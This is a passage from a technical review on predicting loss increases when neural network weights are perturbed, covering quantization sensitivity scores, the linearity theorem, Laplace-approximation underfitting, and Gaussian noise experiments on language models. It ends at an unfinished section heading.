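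In four sets of experiments on small image classifiers trained with randomly chosen bit widths, the rank correlations between the score and the networks' final accuracy were 0.89, 0.77, 0.86 and 0.90. In a fifth experiment, with 50 versions of a network that labels the parts of street scenes, the correlation was 0.86.

Much of this correlation comes from the bit widths. The noise size alone, without curvature, gave correlations of 0.85, 0.60, 0.83 and 0.70 in the first four sets. In the third set, the range of the values being rounded gave a slightly higher correlation than the full score. Curvature helped most in the second and fourth sets.

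A ranking doesn't test the predicted size of the loss change. For Inception-V3, an image classifier, Zandonati and colleagues found that the traces of F_emp and the Hessian had the same pattern across layers but differed by a constant factor. They note that this factor wouldn't change which bit widths a search selects, though it would rescale a prediction in nats. *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a Fisher-based score and the measured loss from rounding blocks of a vision model, but the correlation would be the same if the score were off by a constant factor.

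The choice of data also affects the ranking. In their fourth set, Zandonati and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 with training accuracy and 0.90 with test accuracy, and attributed the difference to overfitting.

### The linearity theorem

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, relate the rounding error in each layer to the perplexity of a language model. Let t² be the squared length of a layer's rounding error divided by the squared length of its weights. For small errors, the theorem states that

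rise in perplexity ≈ sum over layers of αt²

where α is a constant for each layer that doesn't depend on the method of rounding.

For independent noise, this follows from the trace formula. If a layer has d weights that form a vector w, noise of relative size t has variance t²‖w‖²/d per weight. The rise in loss is therefore proportional to t², and for small changes so is the rise in perplexity. To cover any rounding method, the theorem needs the much stronger assumption that each layer's Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the loss curves about equally in every direction within the layer, and that different layers don't interact.

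Malinovskii and colleagues support the assumption by examining the Hessian of a small subset of weights in each layer of a 125-million-weight model, where the diagonal entries stand out. But many small off-diagonal entries can add up, and the spectra measured in language models are far from flat. The theorem probably works in practice because ordinary rounding errors resemble independent noise, which makes the contributions of the off-diagonal entries cancel.

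The test used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. To find each layer's α, Malinovskii and colleagues added Gaussian noise to that layer at 15 different sizes, measured the perplexity and fitted a line. They then rounded the whole model and compared its perplexity on Wikipedia text with the prediction, which is the sum over layers. The prediction was close above 3 bits per weight and diverged below that. Because each α came from measured responses to noise, this tests whether the effects of noise add up across layers and carry over to rounding, but not whether a computed Hessian gives the right α.

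Their perplexities also allow a check on the factor of four. With one of their grids, perplexity rose from 5.607 to 5.908 at 4.26 bits and to 7.110 at 3.25 bits, which correspond to rises in loss of 0.052 and 0.238 nats. Removing one bit therefore multiplied the rise by about 4.5. The grid was designed for Gaussian weights and is unevenly spaced, so the factor needn't be exactly four.

Malinovskii and colleagues used the layers' sensitivity constants to choose a bit width for each layer. At the same average of 3.25 bits, this lowered the perplexity to 6.388, so rounding raised the loss by 0.130 nats instead of 0.238. They estimated the constants from the KL divergence on random tokens, without any real text.

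### Weighting rounding errors by the Fisher information

Several recent methods for rounding a language model's weights minimise the KL divergence from the original model instead of the loss on data. At the original weights, the gradient of this divergence is zero and its Hessian is F. *FastKron* (2026), *G²PTQ* (2026) and *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) all estimate F with labels sampled from the model.

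Other papers start from the loss and add assumptions. *SFMP* (2026) drops the gradient because it assumes the model is well trained, then uses the diagonal of F to allocate bits. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) replaces the Hessian with F and F with F_emp, which can misstate the curvature when the model's probabilities don't match the data. These shortcuts can still lead to good rounded weights, because choosing the weights depends on comparing errors. Predicting the loss on new text would also require the gradient and residual terms.

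Lu and Ni directly tested the predicted size of the KL divergence, and fixed their predictions and scoring rules before each run. They rounded five language models of 4 to 32 billion weights to 8-bit integers, 8-bit floating-point numbers and 4-bit integers, and measured the KL divergence on 256-token passages that the models had generated. They predicted ½ Σᵢ gᵢ²δᵢ², where δᵢ is the rounding error of weight i and g is the gradient of a whole passage's log-likelihood. This sum estimates the diagonal part of ½δᵀFδ because the models had generated the tokens.

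Relative predictions were accurate. Scaling the rounding error on Qwen3-8B down to an eighth of its size changed the ratio of measured to predicted divergence by at most 5 per cent. For 4-bit rounding, predictions calibrated on one grid arrangement matched the measured divergence on the others to within 4 per cent.

Absolute predictions were less reliable. For 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same model, the measured divergence was between 56 and 88 per cent of the prediction, depending on the sample of passages. A few passages have very large gradients, and the top 5 per cent accounted for up to 24 per cent of the prediction. On two further models, dropping the largest 5 per cent of both the measured and the predicted values brought the measured divergence within 15 per cent of the prediction for five of six combinations of model and format.

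Computing the gradients in a 16-bit format caused a different error. It made the prediction about four times too large on one sample, because the gradients of three or four passages out of 512 became extremely large. The error was similar for all three formats, so it would hardly have affected their ranking.

### When rounded language models break the prediction

Lu and Ni scaled the rounding errors down to find out why some predictions failed. The table shows the measured divergence divided by the divergence predicted from the diagonal of F, excluding the extreme passages.

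| Model and format | Full rounding error | Scaled-down error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, 8-bit integers | 1.01 | 1.01 (at ⅛) |
| OLMo-2-7B, 4-bit integers | 1.35 | 1.05 (at ⅛) |
| Qwen3-32B, 4-bit integers | 5.18 | 4.0 (at ¼) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8-bit integers | 4.1 | 27 (at ¼) |

For OLMo-2 at 4 bits, the ratio approaches one as the error shrinks, so the rounding was too coarse for the quadratic expansion. At the full rounding error, a fitted fourth-order term accounted for 22 per cent of the divergence. The size of the divergence did not predict this failure. OLMo-2's divergence was 20.6 nats per passage, or 0.08 per token, while Qwen3-8B's was larger, at 29.7 nats per passage, and remained quadratic.

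For Qwen3-32B, shrinking the rounding error δ barely improved the prediction, which suggests that the problem lies in the Fisher matrix F. Because δ is known, the off-diagonal entries can be included without storing F, by averaging (gᵀδ)², which gives δᵀFδ. Doing this separately for each weight matrix and adding the results raised the prediction 3.6-fold and nearly closed the gap at the smaller scale. Almost all of the increase came from one matrix in the last layer, and most of that came from two of its 25,600 columns, whose rounding errors lined up with the gradient.

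Rounding only this matrix to 4 bits caused a divergence of 196 nats per passage, compared with 27 for all the other matrices together. Stochastic rounding of the same matrix removed the alignment. Lu and Ni expected the cause to be weights rounding to zero, but a check of the weights ruled this out. Neither the weights nor the rounding errors looked unusual on their own.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Small weight changes can switch a token to different subnetworks, which makes the output jump. Rounding to 8 bits changed the selection in 11.7 per cent of cases, and the divergence grew much more slowly than the square of the error. Lu and Ni treat this result as an observation because a control experiment on Qwen3-32B had failed its test.

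On Mistral-7B, which was not used to develop the method, the measured divergence was 1.03 to 1.12 times the prediction for all six formats and mixtures of formats. In all these experiments, Lu and Ni compared the formula only with the KL divergence on generated text, so they did not test the gradient and residual terms, which also affect the loss on real text.

### Longer training and fragility to rounding

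Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that rounding after training harms models more when they were trained on more data, and that extra data eventually makes the rounded model worse. For example, if more training lowers the full-precision loss by 0.03 nats but raises the loss added by rounding from 0.05 to 0.10, the rounded model gets worse by 0.02. They fitted their formulas to more than 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion weights trained on up to 26 billion tokens. According to the news site The Decoder, they studied up to 1,000 training tokens per weight, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20.

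*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) trained a 160-million-weight model on up to 100 billion tokens. At five earlier points in the run, it split off a copy and finished training it by lowering the learning rate. Rounding to 4 bits did about the same damage to every copy, from 75 to 625 tokens per weight. The damage spiked at times during training, which the paper attributes to the training dynamics rather than the amount of data. In SmolLM3, a released model, further training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, and a later stage of training greatly increased it.

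More data probably has the reverse effect very early in training. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained models with randomly initialised ones. Rounding errors built up quickly from layer to layer in the random models and much more slowly in the pretrained ones, and part of this protection developed during pretraining.

According to the noise formula, training can make a network more sensitive to rounding either by raising the trace or by widening the range of the weights, which increases the rounding step Δ at a fixed number of bits. Measuring the trace and the range at each checkpoint would separate the two causes. If the range widened but the curvature stayed the same, rounding to 4 bits would do more damage, but noise of a fixed σ would not.

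## Tests with weights sampled from a Gaussian posterior

Bayesian methods use a probability distribution, the posterior, to describe which weights remain plausible after training, and they average the predictions of many networks sampled from it. The standard approximation to the posterior is a Gaussian based on the second-order expansion of the loss. Sampling from it adds random noise to the trained weights, and the curvature determines how wide the noise is in each direction. The same expansion predicts how much the loss should rise, but in practice the rise is often far larger.

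### The Laplace approximation

The posterior is proportional to the probability that the network gives to its N training examples, multiplied by a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. The usual prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α for every weight. Minus the logarithm of the product is

N L(w) + ½α|w|² + constant

Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, minimises this sum, so the trained weights are the posterior's peak and the sum has zero gradient there. To second order, a step δ away from the peak adds ½δᵀ(NH + αI)δ, where I is the identity matrix. A Gaussian has the same quadratic form in its exponent, so the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance

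Σ = (NH + αI)⁻¹

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) traces the Laplace approximation to the eighteenth century and credits David MacKay with first proposing it for neural networks. The method needs no retraining, but the Hessian H is too large to invert for a modern network. Most versions replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which has no negative eigenvalues, and then simplify G.

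Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks*, revived the method by using the Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC). KFAC stores two small matrices per layer, one with a row and column for each input and one with a row and column for each output. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores two million numbers instead of the trillion in the full curvature matrix.

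### The predicted rise

Putting Σ into the earlier formula ½ tr(HΣ) gives the average rise in training loss. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the noise has variance 1/(Nλ + α), so

average rise ≈ ½ Σᵢ λᵢ/(Nλᵢ + α) = d_eff/(2N), where d_eff = Σᵢ Nλᵢ/(Nλᵢ + α)

The quantity d_eff is the effective number of parameters. Each direction counts for nearly 1 if the data constrain it much more than the prior does, and for nearly 0 in the opposite case. With N = 50,000 and α = 25, which corresponds to a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005, three directions of different curvature compare as follows:

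| Curvature λ | Standard deviation of the noise | Contribution to d_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.99 |
| 0.0005 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.000005 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

A well-constrained direction adds 1/(2N) to the loss regardless of its curvature. The same holds for Jules and colleagues' thermal noise, with the temperature in place of 1/N.

If d_eff is 10,000 and N is 50,000, the predicted rise is 10,000/100,000 = 0.1 nats. With 10,000 fully constrained directions, the standard deviation across draws would be about 0.0014 nats, so almost every sampled network should have a training loss about 0.1 nats higher than the trained network's.

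The rise in held-out loss is ½ tr(HΣ), where H is the curvature on held-out data and Σ is still computed from training curvature. If training has flattened the training loss, the Gaussian is wide and the held-out curvature is larger than the training curvature that set its width. In the earlier classifier with noise only on its bias, held-out curvature was 22 times training curvature, so the same Gaussian would raise held-out loss 22 times as much as training loss.

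### Sampled weights on held-out data

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They fitted a KFAC Gaussian to each network and measured the held-out loss and accuracy.

| Prediction method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
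|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.258 (91.4%) | 0.605 (80.9%) |
| Sampled weights | 0.942 (84.4%) | 2.114 (21.7%) |
| Sampled weights, narrower Gaussian | 0.265 (91.2%) | 0.588 (80.8%) |
| Linearised network, original Gaussian | 0.244 (92.3%) | 0.601 (81.4%) |

Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30 nats, so sampling destroyed most of what the CIFAR-10 network had learned. With 50,000 training images, the formula would give a rise of 1.51 nats only if d_eff were about 151,000.

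These losses understate the damage to a typical sampled network, because the method averages the probabilities from the draws before taking the logarithm. If one draw gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.69 nats, but the two networks have an average loss of 1.20 nats. The averaged prediction can also be better than that of the trained weights, as in the third row for CIFAR-10, even if every draw is worse on its own.

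Researchers call this result underfitting, because the sampled networks no longer fit even the training data. It also occurs in small networks. Immer and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units on eight small classification datasets, and on all eight, sampling from the Gaussian gave a higher held-out loss than the trained weights.

### Noise as wide as the prior

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, give the leading explanation. In directions where G has zero curvature, the variance of the Gaussian is 1/α, set entirely by the prior. A large network has millions of such directions, and the formula predicts no increase in loss along them.

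In the example with α = 25, the noise in flat directions has a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times a typical weight of 0.02. For a network with 10 million weights, where nearly all directions are flat, the noise vector would have a length of about 630, compared with about 63 for the weight vector. The second-order expansion can't be expected to hold over that distance.

The earlier network that multiplies its input by u and then by v shows the mechanism. With 1,000 training examples, all with input 1 and target 1, and a prior with α = 1, weight decay pulls uv down slightly to 0.999, with u and v equal. G has an eigenvalue of about 2 along the direction in which u and v increase together, and 0 along the direction in which one increases and the other decreases. The Gaussian's standard deviation is 0.022 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

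The formula predicts a rise of 1/(2 × 1,000) = 0.0005 nats. But a step of length t along the flat direction changes the product by −t²/2, which adds about t⁴/8 to the loss. With a standard deviation of 1, t⁴ averages 3, so this term adds about 0.375 nats on average. The actual average rise is 0.376 nats, about 750 times the prediction.

Networks that compute the same function lie on the curve uv = constant, and the flat direction is tangent to that curve at the trained weights. The true posterior follows the curve, and the average rise in loss under it is close to 0.0005 nats. A Gaussian can't follow the curve, so it puts much of its probability on networks that fit badly.

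Roy and colleagues tested the explanation by keeping the number of weights fixed and adding training data, which gives G more nonzero eigenvalues and leaves fewer flat directions. The sampled networks then underfitted less. More data also narrows the noise in the curved directions, so this experiment alone doesn't show that the flat directions caused the underfitting.

Their remedy replaces the single Gaussian step with many small random steps, recomputing G after each one so that the noise follows the curve. This consistently improved the fit in their experiments.

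The damage also depends on which weights training finds for a given function. If u = 10 and v = 0.1, the flat direction runs mostly along u, and a step of length t changes the product by only about t²/100. At that point, the same prior-width noise would add about 0.00015 nats instead of 0.375.

### Evaluating the linearised network

Immer and colleagues kept the Gaussian and changed the network used for prediction. They replaced the logits at the perturbed weights with their linear approximation,

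logits at w + δ ≈ logits at w + Jδ

where J is the table of first derivatives, and left the softmax exact. They argue that replacing H with G already amounts to linearising the network. The Gaussian is therefore the posterior of the linearised network, and predictions should come from that network too.

In the product network, the linear approximation depends only on the sum of u and v, which the flat direction leaves unchanged. The loss rises by 0.0005 nats on average, as predicted. On CIFAR-10, linearising reduced the held-out loss from 2.114 to 0.601.

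Comparing the real and linearised networks helps locate the failure because they have the same first derivatives, G and noise. The part of the rise predicted from G, ½ tr(GΣ), is therefore the same for both. Any large difference between them must come from the real network's outputs being nonlinear in the weights. The effects of this nonlinearity include the residual term R, which matters even for tiny steps, and the higher-order terms, which matter only for large ones.

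Shrinking the noise separates the two. The table shows the ratios of the actual average rise to the rises predicted from G and from the exact Hessian H when each draw for the product network is multiplied by a constant.

| Draws multiplied by | Actual ÷ predicted from G | Actual ÷ predicted from H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 752 | 376 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 1.04 |

The ratio for H approaches 1, so H is the right matrix and the original noise was too large. The ratio for G approaches 2 because weight decay left an error of 0.001 in the output, which gives H a curvature of 0.001 along the direction where G has none. The wrong matrix accounts for a factor of 2, and the excess noise for a factor of 376.

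The linearised network isn't guaranteed to do well on new data. A direction that is flat on every training input receives noise as wide as the prior, but it may be curved on held-out inputs. If 10 million such directions had an average held-out curvature of 0.000001, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would add 0.2 nats to the held-out loss, twice the rise predicted for the training data in the earlier example. This is partly intended on inputs unlike the training data, where the method is supposed to become less certain.

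### Crude curvature and other explanations

A diagonal or Kronecker-factored covariance could also cause underfitting. Suppose the data constrain 10,000 directions in a network with a million weights, and every weight's own curvature is well above α/N. A diagonal approximation gives weight i a variance of 1/(NHᵢᵢ), so each weight adds 1/(2N) to the loss. With N = 50,000, the total is 10 nats, compared with 0.1 under the full covariance.

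The shortcut d_eff/(2N) fails here because it assumes the covariance is the inverse of the full curvature matrix. The general formula ½ tr(HΣ) still gives the correct 10 nats if the loss is quadratic over the range of the sampled perturbations. An experimenter can check the formula's value by averaging ½δᵀHδ over the draws, which takes one Hessian-vector product per draw.

The small datasets of Immer and colleagues allow a comparison of the two causes. The table gives held-out losses for three of the eight:

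| Prediction method | Vehicle | Satellite | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.420 | 0.230 | 0.094 |
| Sampled weights, full covariance | 0.885 | 0.482 | 0.875 |
| Linearised network, full covariance | 0.428 | 0.241 | 0.250 |
| Linearised network, diagonal covariance | 0.618 | 0.327 | 0.409 |

The diagonal covariance did worse than the full one, but on all eight datasets the linearised network with a diagonal covariance still beat sampled weights with a full covariance. The diagonal approximation therefore hurts performance but can't be the main reason the sampled weights did badly. On the digits data, even the linearised network with the full covariance was much worse than the trained weights, so that gap must have another cause, such as a prior too wide for the amount of data.

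Using G instead of H also widens the Gaussian. In the product network, using the exact Hessian H halves the variance along the nearly flat direction and reduces the average rise in loss from 0.376 to 0.094 nats. This is still more than 100 times the 0.00075 nats that d_eff/(2N) gives for H.

Immer and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with two weights, a slope and an offset, fitted to six points. In a long simulation of the true posterior, all the slopes were positive. The Gaussian from H was narrower than the one from G, but both included negative slopes, which reverse the model's predictions. Sampling weights from either Gaussian led to underfitting.

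### Shrinking the noise

Practitioners were narrowing the Gaussian before this explanation was available. *Practical Bayesian Learning of Neural Networks via Adaptive Optimisation Methods* (2018) recommends tuning both N and the prior variance on validation data, instead of setting N to the number of training examples. *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) describes tuning the prior's precision α after training as common practice.

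Raising N narrows the noise only in directions with curvature, while raising α also narrows it in the flat directions. In the product network, multiplying N by 100 in the covariance built from G leaves the average rise at about 0.375 nats. Multiplying α by 100 reduces it to about 0.0005 nats, close to what the formula predicts for the new covariance. But as Immer and colleagues point out, the trained weights are then no longer at the peak of the posterior that the Gaussian is meant to approximate.

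The method of Ritter and colleagues narrows the Gaussian in a less obvious way. KFAC approximates a layer's curvature along each direction by a product of two numbers, q and r, one from each small matrix, and the exact precision is qr + α. To simplify the calculation, the method uses (q + √α)(r + √α) instead, which adds √α(q + r). If q = 100, r = 0 and α = 1, the precision rises from 1 to 101, and the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.1. This direction has no curvature, so the formula's assumptions were most likely to fail there. The third row of the CIFAR-10 table uses this version, and Immer and colleagues conclude that the extra narrowing prevented underfitting.

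Daxberger and colleagues compared most of the common variants on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. When they fitted the Gaussian after training, adding noise only to the last layer usually worked better than adding it to all the weights, because it underfitted less. This agrees with the leading explanation, since the logits are linear in the last layer's weights, so the linearised prediction is exact there. Diagonal covariances did significantly worse than KFAC.

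Their recommended version puts a KFAC Gaussian on the last layer and computes the average prediction with a formula instead of sampling. It lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on images from other datasets from 76 to 69 per cent. Such results show that the Gaussian is useful for estimating uncertainty, but they are little evidence of how random noise on every weight affects the network.

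### Recent work and language models

Recent papers still start from the premise that networks with sampled weights underfit. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls the underfitting severe, and *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) presents linearisation as the response to it. The software library *laplax* (2025) supports both sampled and linearised prediction.

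Other methods add noise only along the flat directions. *Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) projects the noise onto the directions in which G is zero, so the linearised network's predictions on the training data don't change. In the product network this would remove the 0.0005 nats and keep the 0.375, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the real network. *VIKING* (2025) uses similar noise during training, so the weights can move to regions where the real network's likelihood is less sensitive to it, and updates the projection as the weights change.

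There is little direct evidence for language models. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) relies on a 2023 comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which sampling with a full covariance gave more accurate and better calibrated predictions than two closed-form approximations. Both approximations start from a Gaussian over the model's outputs, usually obtained by linearising the model. The comparison is therefore probably between ways of averaging predictions, and it does not show how much worse a language model gets when all its weights change.

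The formula gives an upper limit for the rise in training loss, because d_eff can't exceed the number of weights when no curvature is negative. For a model with 10 billion weights trained once on 10 trillion tokens, treating each token as one example, the limit is 0.0005 nats per token. If a sampled copy of this model were 0.05 nats per token worse on its training text, the covariance would have to be wrong or the noise too large for the expansion to be accurate.

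## Random noise in language models

Researchers who add plain Gaussian noise to all of a language model's weights mostly want to know how far fine-tuning can move the weights before the model loses its skills. They usually measure task scores, such as the share of programming problems solved. Noise affects these scores quite differently from the loss, and a reader can easily mistake the difference for a failure of the formula.

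### A flat top and a cliff

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added noise to Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion weights. They drew one random direction, scaled it to a series of noise sizes, and tested the model on programming, school mathematics, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. The programming scores were:

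| σ | Share of programming problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change up to σ = 0.0015. Chen and colleagues call this flat stretch a basin. Other random directions gave nearly identical results, which is consistent with the earlier variance formula for a network with many curved directions.

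Larger models tolerated more noise. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had no visible flat stretch, and the flat stretch was nearly twice as wide for the 32-billion-weight model as for the 7-billion-weight model. If these last two models collapse at the same rise in loss, nearly doubling the tolerated σ means the larger one has about a quarter of the trace, even though it has more than four times as many weights.

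Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, ran a similar test with 240 random draws for each setting and 320 mathematics questions. Their average changes imply roughly these scores:

| Weights | No noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.03 | about 0 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | about 0 |
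| 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.72 | about 0 |
| 7 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | about 0 |

The trend with size is clear between the smallest and largest models, but the 1.5-billion-weight model kept slightly more of its score at σ = 0.003 than the 3-billion-weight model did.

Chen and colleagues also used gradients to search for the most harmful perturbation of the same length. Along these directions, every skill reached its worst score at the smallest step they tried. Their proven guarantee covers all directions, but for Qwen2.5-7B it holds only within a distance of about 0.01 from the trained weights. Random noise with σ = 0.003 moves the weights by about 250, and the model still solves most problems.

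### A tenfold discrepancy in the noise scale

The paper's noise scales are inconsistent. It reports, from a hypothesis test at 99 per cent confidence, that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the refusal score exactly unchanged at σ = 0.01. But the same model could no longer solve any programming problems at σ = 0.006, and Liang and colleagues found that its mathematics score was near zero at σ = 0.01.

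The σ values in the appendix that describes the test are probably ten times too high. The appendix gives σ = 0.03 for a setting that the main text gives as 0.003, and it reports results at 0.01 and 0.02 although the test's stated range ends at 0.003. Dividing by ten places the figure of 90 per cent of directions at σ = 0.001, which agrees with the measured refusal scores. A tenfold error in σ would change a quadratic prediction a hundredfold, so the table of scores is a safer starting point for using these results.

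### Why the loss changes smoothly

Models in these tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Even a small change in the probabilities changes the loss, but it changes the answer only if a different token becomes the most probable.

Suppose the right token leads its only rival by 2 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.88. Noise on the weights shifts this lead by a random amount with standard deviation s, which grows in proportion to σ when the noise is small. Suppose also that a correct answer needs 100 such tokens in a row, with independent shifts:

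| s | Average rise in loss per token (nats) | Chance that one token flips | Chance that all 100 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003 | almost 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.00003 | 0.997 |
| 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.16 | almost 0 |

Between s = 0.5 and s = 1, the rise in loss becomes about four times as large, as the quadratic formula predicts, with no sudden jump. Over the same range, the score falls from nearly perfect to 0.10.

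A prediction in nats therefore doesn't determine a task score. In the example, a rise of 0.056 nats ruins 90 per cent of the 100-token answers but only about 2 per cent of the one-token answers. This could partly explain why programming suffered before general knowledge, which the researchers test with multiple-choice questions. The score is also unsuitable for testing the formula, because its derivatives at the trained weights are zero unless a token is exactly on the edge of flipping. A Taylor expansion of the score would therefore predict no change at any noise size.

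Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds alone don't explain the basins. When they asked noisy copies of the model for help hacking into a government database, the copies still refused, though many of the tokens in their answers had changed. If a changed token often leaves the answer correct, the flat stretch will be wider than in the example.

An earlier study, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), found both shapes. Random perturbations near the trained weights left open models about as safe as before, while their capability peaked at the trained weights and declined gradually. Chen and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to that study's use of likelihood to measure capability, and they also found a smooth curve when they switched to a likelihood-based test. The distances in the two studies are not comparable. *AsFT* (2025), a paper on safer fine-tuning, defines the earlier study's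 perturbations using directions of length one. In a model with seven billion weights, a step of that length would correspond to a σ of 0.000012.

### The rise in nats

Chen and colleagues also measured the loss directly after adding noise to a much smaller model, a GPT-2-style network with 127 million weights that they trained on web text. The last column below shows what the rise in loss would be if it grew in proportion to σ² from its value at σ = 0.01.

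| σ | Loss (nats) | Rise | Rise if quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | | |
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 3.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 3.29 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 4.62 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 6.08 | 3.03 | 0.72 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 4.36 | 0.98 |

The rise in loss looks quadratic up to about σ = 0.01 and then becomes steeper. If the rise of 0.08 nats at σ = 0.01 were purely quadratic, the trace of the Hessian would be 1,600. Fitting a quadratic and a fourth-order term to the rises at σ = 0.010 and 0.015 gives a trace of about 1,200, and the fourth-order term accounts for a quarter of the rise at σ = 0.01. This fit predicts a rise of 0.58 nats at σ = 0.02, close to the measured 0.63. The published losses have only two decimal places, too few to choose between the two estimates of the trace.

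On a log-log plot of the increase in loss against σ, the slope reaches about 4 between σ = 0.020 and 0.025, then falls to about 2.4 at the largest noise, where the model has lost most of what it learned. Even a slope near 2 there would not show that the quadratic approximation holds, because the loss increases by more than four times the predicted amount.

Chen and colleagues did not predict the increase in loss from the Hessian or the Fisher information, so their results show how the increase grows with σ but not whether a separately measured curvature predicts its size in nats. Estimating the trace of this model's curvature matrix with random probes, and checking whether it falls between about 1,200 and 1,600, would complete the test. Zhang and colleagues made that kind of comparison for BERT, but on training data and over a narrow range of σ. Lu and Ni made one for rounding in much larger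 models, but measured the KL divergence on generated text.

Training with noise can reduce the curvature. Chen and colleagues trained a second copy of the network while adding fresh noise of σ = 0.01 to its weights at every step. Without noise, its loss was 3.11 nats, 0.06 worse than the ordinary copy's. At σ = 0.01, both copies had a loss of 3.13, and at σ = 0.02 the noise-trained copy's loss was 3.19, compared with 3.68 for the ordinary copy. Noise of σ = 0.01 raised the noise-trained copy's loss by about 0.02 nats and the ordinary copy's by about 0.08, which suggests that the noise-trained copy's trace is roughly a quarter as large.

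They also propose that random noise does at least as much damage as benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on data similar to the original. Their measurements don't support this for weight changes of equal length. Fine-tuning the ordinary network on another collection of web text raised its loss on the original text by 0.46 nats after the weights had moved as far as noise of σ = 0.00005 would move them. Random noise a hundred times longer raised the loss by only 0.02 nats. Fine-tuning follows gradients, so its steps can line up with steep directions, along which random noise has only a small component.

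### Longer pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether noise does more damage to models trained on more data. They trained separate models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. Their main results are for models with 30 million weights, which received about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight. They then added Gaussian noise in proportion to each weight's spread at initialisation, so that every model received the same noise.

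For a fixed noise size, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens. Noise that raises the loss by r nats raises a perplexity of P by P(eʳ − 1). P fell during training, so r must have grown too.

As training data increased, the noisy model's perplexity first fell and then rose, because more data at first improved the model by more than it increased the damage from noise, and later by less. With larger noise, perplexity started rising at a smaller amount of data.

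Springer and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network, which learns the components of its target one at a time, strongest first. Learning a component of strength s lowers the squared error by s². However, the noise in each layer is then multiplied by the weights the other layer has learned for that component, which raises the average error by 2dγ²s, where d is the width of the network and γ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the trace formula, the component adds 4ds to the trace.

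With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a component of strength 0.8 lowers the error by 0.64 and adds 0.40 through the noise, so the noisy network improves. Learning a component of strength 0.2 lowers the error by 0.04 and adds 0.10, so the noisy network gets worse. The network learns the weaker components last, so its error under noise follows a U shape, first falling and then rising. Language models are not linear, but the example shows how a network can improve while becoming more sensitive to noise.

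The paper's best-known figures are about fine-tuning, not noise. After fine-tuning, OLMo-1B, an open model, scored up to 3 per cent lower on an instruction-following test and about 2 per cent lower on a set of science questions when pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. A related model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend in their 127-million-weight network, whose flat region widened throughout pretraining. The two results may cover different stages of training, since Chen and colleagues' run ended at about 160 tokens per weight and Springer and colleagues' shortest runs used about 130. Sensitivity could fall early in training and rise later. The learning rate could also explain some of the difference, because it was still high at the intermediate points of Chen and colleagues' single run. The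 evidence from rounding, described earlier, is also mixed.

### When noise improves a task

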